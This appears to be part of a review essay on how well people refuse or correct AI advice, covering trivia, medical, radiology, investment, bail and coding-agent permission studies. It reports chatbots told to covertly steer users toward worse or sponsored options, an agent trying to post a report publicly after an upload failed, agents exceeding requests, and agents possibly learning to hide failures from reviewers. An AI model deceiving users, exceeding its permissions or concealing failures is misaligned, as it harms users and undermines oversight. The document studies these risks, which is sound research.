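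People declined far fewer questions when the AI was available. In the first experiment, they declined 36 per cent of questions without the AI and 6 per cent with it. The live model had failed on about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers and found shares of 44 and 3 per cent. In the later experiments, the researchers also paid some participants for accuracy. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

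| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without and with AI | Correct, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3 | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Paid participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only with a better than even chance of being right. In the third experiment, the paid participants without AI got 27 per cent of the questions right and 32 per cent wrong, and lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 16 per cent right and 76 per cent wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

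Payment made people more careful. In the third experiment, paid participants asked the AI for help on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage declining less when the AI was available, but they found no such difference in any of the three experiments. The AI affected declining far more than payment did.

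Across the unpaid groups, people with AI got 9 per cent of the questions right and people without it got 27.5 per cent, so the AI must have led many people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the second experiment, unpaid participants' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. People who are that sure of an answer have little reason to veto it.

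These participants had no particular reason to expect such a bad adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues report that stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly, and trusting AI on trivia probably serves people well most of the time. The stakes were also tiny. Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

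### Doctors who saw the results

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians evidence that contradicted an AI's classification of patients. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as having high sensitivity to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. In fact, the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

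| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
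| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the AI's error led physicians to withhold a useful drug from patients who should have received it. The average physician withheld it from 13 of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label, which prevented about 7 recoveries. In the other group, the average physician withheld it from about 3 patients, which prevented fewer than 2 recoveries.

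A physician could have seen that the labels meant nothing by comparing the treated patients in the two groups, who had the same 70 per cent chance of recovery. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the observed recovery rates would often differ by 10 points or more by chance. But these differences would favour each label equally often, so they cannot explain why the physicians on average rated the drug 18 points higher for patients with the favourable label.

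The second experiment was harder because physicians could discover that the drug was useless only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. A physician who followed the labels left only 6 or 7 of the 30 patients in the favourable group untreated, on average, and saw many recoveries after treatment. Physicians who gave more doses also rated the drug as more effective, with a correlation of 0.57 for patients with the unfavourable label and 0.23 for the others. Following the AI's advice thus reduced the evidence that could have shown it to be wrong, much as the user in the confidence game could not check an offer she had refused.

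Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this may be sensible, since medical training teaches doctors to follow validated classifications and participants were not told whether this one had been tested. The participants were self-declared physicians recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. In practice, a doctor would also know the patient's history and have more than two options. The experiments had no comparison group with labels from a human source. In an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels not attributed to an AI, so the results may apply to labels in general.

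### Correcting an adviser that is sometimes wrong

An adviser that is usually right is a better test of a veto, because the decision-maker then has to pick out the errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column below is calculated for that mix of 28 right and 12 wrong.

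| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who copied every AI suggestion would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Radiologists with little or moderate experience did worse than that, and the most experienced did about the same. All three groups failed to correct most of the wrong suggestions, and they gave a wrong rating on about a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI had suggested the right one. More experienced radiologists corrected more of the wrong suggestions, but they rejected right ones almost as often as the others did.

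The study had few readers and used a simulated system, whose 30 per cent error rate came after ten correct suggestions. A hospital might see fewer errors, but its radiologists would then get less practice at spotting them.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent used. Some received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors, and they scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether they would have done worse without it.

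Warnings about AI errors seem to make people more alert to them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of a biased AI. Afterwards, 93 per cent of those who had been warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 82 per cent of the others. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, about 24 and 21 per cent, but people can't tell from an error rate which recommendations to reject.

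People may also follow an AI when they could have found the right answer themselves. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants misclassified an average of 0.7 of ten critical tissue samples without help, so the task was fairly easy, but 2.2 with help from a biased AI. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because the participants had enough information to reject the advice. They still accepted most of the AI's errors far less often than the radiologists did, which suggests that people are better at refusing bad advice when they can easily check it.

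### The same adviser, right and wrong

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured both acceptance and rejection of advice, using the same adviser and the same decision. Each of 2,300 investors first chose how much to invest per period, between 15 and 100 units, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent at the end, and fund B charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

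For any given amount invested, one fund was better whatever the index did. For an investor who put in 50 units, fund A was better, worth (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units before market returns, against (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 for fund B. For 100 units, fund B was better, at 91.2 against 89.2. Investors could have found the better fund with simple arithmetic, but without advice only 64 per cent chose it.

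Other investors could chat with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, before choosing. They did not know that the researchers had instructed it to promote one of the funds, picked at random. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99 per cent of the time, so it could usually tell when it was promoting the worse fund. In other groups, the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund.

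The table shows how often investors followed each kind of adviser. The last row gives the share who chose each fund without any advice.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the worse fund when the adviser promoted it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 66% | 22 points |
| Human lay adviser | 80% | 51% | 29 points |
| None | 64% | 36% | 27 points |

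The chatbot raised the share of investors choosing the better fund by 24 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and the share choosing the worse fund by 29 points when it promoted that one. The last column, which measures how well investors separated good advice from bad, was smaller with the chatbot than with no adviser. The conversation therefore made people more likely to accept a recommendation without making them any better at judging it.

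At these rates, such a chatbot improves investors' average choice only if it promotes the better fund more than about 56 per cent of the time. For the human advisers, the threshold is about 48 per cent, because investors were better at resisting their bad advice.

The same figures suggest how much a persuasive adviser can reduce the value of a veto. In the off-switch game, the coding agent gained 2.8 by upgrading a library without asking and 6 by waiting for a user who never erred. If the user instead accepted good and bad upgrades as often as these investors accepted good and bad recommendations, waiting would be worth 6 × 0.87 − 3.2 × 0.66, or about 3.1. Her veto would then add about 0.3, roughly a tenth of the 3.2 that a perfect veto adds. Choosing a fund is not the same as approving an upgrade, so the calculation is only an illustration.

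Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for the source of the chatbot's advantage. The chatbot and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors and used similar arguments, such as references to the fees. The chatbot's messages were longer, and GPT-5 mini rated them as more persuasive. These ratings accounted for a considerable share of the gap, but they are weak evidence because the same model wrote the chatbot's messages. In a smaller group of 200 investors, the gap narrowed but did not close when the human advisers were people who said they worked as financial advisers.

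### Turning down good advice

The investors also made the opposite error of rejecting good advice. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 13 per cent still chose the worse one, and 20 per cent did when the adviser was human. Differences in taste or attitude to risk cannot justify these choices, because one fund was better in every possible outcome. The radiologists who gave the wrong rating despite a correct suggestion made a similar mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in older research people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, although giving it equal weight would make them more accurate.

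In surveys, people rate advice lower when they think it comes from an AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two studies in which 2,280 people read identical medical advice. They rated it as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought that an AI had written it, alone or together with a physician. But they were judging advice given to someone else, and people may still follow advice that they rate as less reliable.

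Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's work that had been marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. A list showed which of the work's five parts were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The outcome was the distance between the teacher's own mark and the fair one, which would be 3 for a teacher who left the mark at 5.

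| The original mark was | From a colleague | From an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an algorithm had made it. The difference was 0.30 marks after statistical adjustment, the basis for the paper's 22 per cent figure, and 0.20 marks, or about 14 per cent, in the raw averages. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although a test pooling the two versions did find a difference between them.

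The teachers deferred more to a harsh mark from the algorithm than to one from a human colleague, although they rated the algorithm lower on ability, fairness and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues attribute the deference mostly to how able the teachers thought the algorithm was. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings, because the teachers rated the colleague's ability higher in both versions. The researchers also collected the ratings only after the teachers had given their marks. In the first of the two physician experiments, neither attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of the system predicted how much physicians followed it. So surveying hospital staff about their trust in AI would tell a hospital little about which proposals they would refuse.

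The source label also mattered much less than the suggested mark. Whichever source the teachers saw, they corrected only about a third to a half of an error they could have found by counting. When the source was a human colleague, they corrected less of a lenient error than of a harsh one. People seem to start from the number they are given and adjust too little, which would weaken a veto over a human adviser too.

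### Advisers with something to sell

Few experiments have given an AI adviser its own interests and varied what people knew about those interests. Three appeared in 2026, as preprints or working papers, and none studied professionals making decisions in their own field.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Depending on their group, readers used an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no steering as zero.

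| How readers met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22% | 3% |
| First in the chatbot's list, neutral wording | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Persuasion by the chatbot tripled that share, while a prominent position had little effect. The warning and labels lowered the share by less than 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the chatbot had to hide its intent, it was less persuasive, but its persuasion was harder to notice. Of the readers who chatted with an openly persuasive chatbot without labels, only 22 per cent reported any bias,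 and those who did usually named the right books. This suggests that readers missed the bias mainly because they did not suspect the chatbot.

The readers who ignored the labels may not have made a mistake. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others. Readers also valued the books they chose. They could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the rest. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, from roughly a third. The fall was as large among readers who had seen the labels all along.

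In the fund experiment, people lost money by ignoring the adviser's interest. Greubel and colleagues told some investors that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant playing the bank would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. Of those told this, 90 per cent followed the chatbot when it promoted the better fund and 65 per cent when it promoted the worse one. Among the others, 87 and 66 per cent did, so the disclosure did not significantly change either figure. The researchers had expected it to make people more sceptical.

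But the disclosure left out the facts an investor most needed, which were the size of the bonus and which fund would trigger it. The clinician in the cheap-talk game can subtract 0.05 because she knows the adviser leans upwards by that amount, but an investor who doesn't know the size or direction of the bias can't make such a correction. She could still have treated the recommendation as weak evidence and compared the fees herself, but the results give no sign that the disclosure led many investors to do so.

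Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy on one of 60 issues. One group saw no disclosure, and a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its purpose. The model behaved the same way in all three groups.

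Support for the policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 30 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reported the same result for written messages in an earlier experiment with 1,601 Americans. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. This rule resembles the label, the weaker of the two disclosures.

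People who saw the instructions found the conversation more manipulative, argued against it more in their minds and considered the campaign's methods less acceptable, but about half of the persuasive effect remained. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure worked, because it revealed the position, the method and the order to conceal all at once. They also chose issues on which AI had proved persuasive before, and they measured opinions on questions with no right or wrong answer, straight after the chat. A company that expected such a reaction would have a reason to describe its chatbot's purpose vaguely, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

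This result may differ from the other two because people learned exactly what the adviser was trying to achieve and that it had been told to hide this. The book buyers knew which items had sponsors but had little reason to care, and the investors didn't know which way the adviser was biased, though they had good reason to care. The outcomes also differ, since people can hold back an opinion on a policy more easily than a choice they have to make within minutes. No experiment has yet given the full disclosure to people facing a decision with a right answer.

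Such an experiment would show whether disclosure helps people reject bad advice or only makes them trust all advice less. Suppose that full disclosure halved the chatbot's influence on the investors, whether its advice was good or bad. About 75 per cent would choose the better fund after good advice, instead of 87, and 49 per cent after bad advice, instead of 34. If the chatbot promoted the better fund half the time, the overall share choosing that fund would rise from 61 per cent to 62. If it did so nine times out of ten, the share would fall from 82 per cent to 73. The chatbot would still need to promote the better fund more than 56 per cent of the time for investors to do better with it than without it, because halving its influence shrinks the gains from good advice and the losses from bad advice in the same proportion.

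## Field evidence from courts, hiring, medicine and software agents

Participants in the laboratory experiments had little to lose whether or not they followed the advice. A bail judge who ignores a recommendation may have to answer for what the defendant does next, and a programmer who approves one may lose files. Courts, employers, hospitals and software companies keep records of such decisions, which show how people use a veto at work.

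Most of the tools behind these records are simple statistical scores. A bail score adds up points for things such as prior arrests. It is not rewarded when a judge agrees with it and does not change when she refuses, so it has no incentive to mislead her. The evidence therefore shows how people use a veto, but very little about whether an adviser would be honest. Coding agents are closer to the advisers in the theory, but the figures on them also describe the users' behavior.

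### Bail judges who overrule a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies bail decisions by 62 judges in 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free until the case ends. By law, the judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper, and the published abstract gives the same main results.

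An algorithm gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, as it is in about 16 per cent of cases, and release otherwise. The new-arrest score is based on points that run from 0 to 30, but the judge sees only the score from 1 to 6. This is pooling, although the designers did it for simplicity and not to hide information.

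The judge also sees facts that the algorithm ignores, such as a detailed description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer, and she may overrule the recommendation for any reason. The researchers treat her decision as a choice between release and detention, and count a defendant who cannot pay bail as detained. With only two options, rejecting the recommended one means choosing the other, so a veto gives her nearly the same power as a free choice.

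The judges paid attention to the recommendations. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the score crossed from 5 to 6 and the recommendation changed from release to detention. But they overruled 18 per cent of recommendations overall, including 54 per cent of those to detain and 12 per cent of those to release. Because the algorithm recommends release far more often than detention, in slightly more than half of the overrides the judge detained someone the algorithm had recommended releasing.

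### Judging an override when the outcome is missing

When a judge overrules a recommendation to release a defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have turned up in court, because someone in jail cannot miss a court date. The user in the confidence game had the same problem.

Simple comparisons between judges and algorithms are misleading because nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose the algorithm would have released 100 defendants and the judge jails 10 of them. If she picked the 10 most likely to abscond, the other 90 will behave better on average than the full 100 would have, so grading the algorithm on those 90 would make it look better than it is. Making assumptions about the jailed defendants does not help much. If the assumptions can range from all of them misbehaving to none, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm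 could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's rota. Which judge a defendant meets depends on who is on shift, so judges see similar defendants but release very different shares of them. The method has four steps:

1. Take all the defendants at or below some cut-off on the risk score. For each judge, plot the share of this group that she released against the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested again. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The value there estimates how the whole group would have behaved if everyone had gone free, which is what would have happened if the algorithm had released exactly this group.
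2. Repeat this for other cut-offs. The result is a curve that gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. It is 13.8 per cent when the algorithm releases just over 80 per cent of defendants and 14.7 per cent when it releases everyone.
3. Compare each judge with the curve at her own release rate. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers, but ranks defendants as the algorithm does, lies on the curve. If she is better at predicting misconduct, she lies below it, and if she is worse, above it.
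4. Correct for chance, because the estimate for any one judge is imprecise, and work out what share of judges lies on each side.

Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, and 16 per cent of those released miss court or are arrested. Her misconduct rate is about 2 points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate, so her overrides did harm by this measure.

By this method, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, which is about 300 offences a year. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released, so on average the people they jailed were less likely to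 commit misconduct than the people they released.

The comparison with random release is much less certain than the first two estimates. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about 40 per cent. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of about 6 points and is probably above three-quarters, and the average rise in misconduct has a standard error of 0.5 points. Extending the line with a different statistical method gave a misconduct rate for everyone of 13.5 per cent instead of 14.7.

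A judge might also look unskilled because she worries mainly about violence and tolerates missed court dates. But Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge who releases people because they have a family to support would still look unskilled, but the law does not allow her to consider that for its own sake.

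The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. So a court that tracked only override rates could not tell useful overrides from harmful ones. Years of experience, gender, race and party affiliation did not predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

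The two groups seem to differ in how they use information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, although that arrest gave them almost no information about later defendants.

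Judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64. A court might therefore want to let only the skilled judges overrule the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are generally too noisy to identify the skilled ones reliably.

### Hiring, medicine and sentencing

Angelova and colleagues cite several studies of overrides in other professions, including Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), which found that hiring managers who overruled recommendations often ended up with worse hires. A high override rate was a warning sign among these managers, but it was uninformative among the bail judges. Like courts, employers are missing some outcomes, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

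In medicine, Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied guidelines for patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more, in which case some departures reflect expertise.

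In a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), algorithmic predictions did not, on average, make professional radiologists more likely to decide correctly unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. This fits the laboratory finding that people deciding whether to follow AI advice are not very good at telling when it is wrong.

The method used for bail works less well for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2022) studied criminal sentencing, where a judge may pursue several aims at once. A risk score typically predicts an outcome related to only some of those aims, so a judge who departs from it may be misjudging risk or putting another aim first.

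### How a recommendation shifts the blame

A recommendation can change a decision without giving the judge any new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky. Before June 2011, bail judges there saw each defendant's risk score but received no recommendation. After that, they also received a recommendation if the score was below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. As McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, the predictions themselves had not changed.

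Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who follows an official recommendation to release can point to it if the defendant is arrested again, but a judge who overruled a recommendation has to defend her own decision.

In a made-up example, a judge assigns a loss of 0.2 to jailing someone and a loss of 1 to releasing someone who then offends. Without a recommendation, she releases anyone whose risk of offending is below 20 per cent. If a recommendation to release reduces the loss from a bad release to 0.8, her threshold rises to 25 per cent. If a recommendation to detain raises that loss to 1.6, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. She would then jail a defendant with a 16 per cent risk whom she would otherwise have released, even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

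Blame weakens a veto because the adviser's proposal no longer has to beat the default on its merits. In the hospital example with a default of 0.40, a clinician who knows that the patient is at 0.40 would refuse any stronger treatment. If blame for refusing the AI system adds 0.01 to her loss, she will accept anything up to 0.50. A biased adviser that learned this could get stronger treatments past her. A bail score cannot exploit this, but a system trained on whether people accept its proposals might.

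Fear of blame could still improve decisions if most people who overrule an algorithm do it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, those judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and the misconduct rate changed little throughout, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the recommendations more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

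People who follow a machine's advice can still be blamed when things go wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes the academic Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the human in a highly automated system may absorb the blame when the whole system fails. The same column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. If a fault gets through, the senior engineer is on record as approving a change that she may have had little time to check. The official recommendation gave the Kentucky judges some protection from blame, but an engineer who approves an agent's code may have none.

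### How often people refuse a coding agent

Coding agents produce the largest record of people accepting and refusing AI proposals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked the user for permission before running a command. It can also present a plan for the whole task, and the user can interrupt it while it works. The table combines figures from two 2026 Anthropic publications, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*.

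| What the user can stop | How often users stop it |
|---|---|
| A single command, before it runs | 3% of requests |
| A plan for the task | 39% of plans |
| An agent at work, new users | 5% of turns |
| An agent at work, experienced users | About 9% of turns |

Users who approve 97 per cent of commands aren't necessarily careless. Most commands are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, as the clinician did in the veto game. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires giving them a proposal they ought to refuse.

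In an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each command so the user doesn't have to, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

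The testers also added almost nothing to the classifier. The classifier alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, which also lets its agent work for longer without stopping. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users do. The fall over a session may not be due to fatigue alone, since testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. But testers refused only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, so the permission prompt is probably a poor safeguard even allowing for these objections.

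Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. The bail data also cover only selected cases, but Anthropic's comparison had no random assignment to correct for the selection.

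### Requests that tell the user too little

Part of the problem lies in the requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' use of files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

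A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The request is honest, because the agent does intend to run that command, but almost uninformative, because the user cannot tell from it what will happen to her files.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 agent systems and found that most ask for approval of single commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to review a plan and later the finished change, and lets her attach comments. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automatically approves operations inside a sandbox (a closed-off working area) and asks only about those that would leave it.

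Refusing a command also has less effect than a veto in the theory, because the agent can try again. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal. The next proposal may be worse. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. Practitioners in the study also described agents that respected every permission boundary and still did more than they were asked to. A user who checks each command for danger can easily miss this, because no single command is out of bounds.

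### What changes with experience

People hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

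*Let the Agent Do It?* more cautiously suggests that users may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. The usage data cannot separate these explanations. They are also weak evidence of how any one person changes, since users who disliked the tool probably stopped long before their 750th session.

People keep more control over the plan than over its execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions. Users therefore have reason to scrutinise plans more than commands, which may partly explain why they reject plans 13 times as often.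 Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, because the user can say what she wants instead.

A plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. To save time, they took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this oversight efficient rather than perfect, and they expect less experienced users to have more trouble.

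### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. They start from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. First, users who have to approve many requests while doing their own jobs stop reading them closely. Second, as the agent does more of the work, users lose the skill they need to judge it. Third, if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, later versions of the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking.

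The figures from Claude Code support the first part fairly well. Users refuse only 3 per cent of commands, and testers caught fewer dangerous ones later in a session. But this loss of attention happens over minutes or hours, and a break might reverse it.

The second part concerns skill over months or years, and none of these figures come from following the same people for that long. More experienced users interrupt more often, which is slight evidence against it. In Anthropic's study, sessions reached verified success 28 to 33 per cent of the time when users had at least intermediate expertise in the task, compared with 15 per cent for novices. Expertise still matters when an agent does most of the work, but the study doesn't show whether people keep it. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people who rely on AI in other tasks lose skills.

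Mitchell and colleagues describe the third part only as a potential feedback loop. The training studies described earlier make it plausible, because models trained on approval learned to win approval without being right more often. If the agent can also predict which failures a user will miss, the user's veto gives the agent an incentive to hide those failures. The usage figures don't show whether developers train on approvals of individual commands.

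Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem. One of their own proposals is to define what an agent may do without approval, so that people save their attention for decisions that need it.

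Auto mode applies this idea, but it gives a second AI system, a classifier, most of the veto over commands. The user gets the veto back if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. She then has to decide the cases that were hardest for the classifier, after a long stretch of deciding almost none. Bainbridge's irony would fully apply to her, which is a reason to doubt her judgement in those cases, although the testers who saw every request also did very badly.

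### A legal right to refuse and the ability to use it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, intervene in the system's operation, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse its outputs. The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

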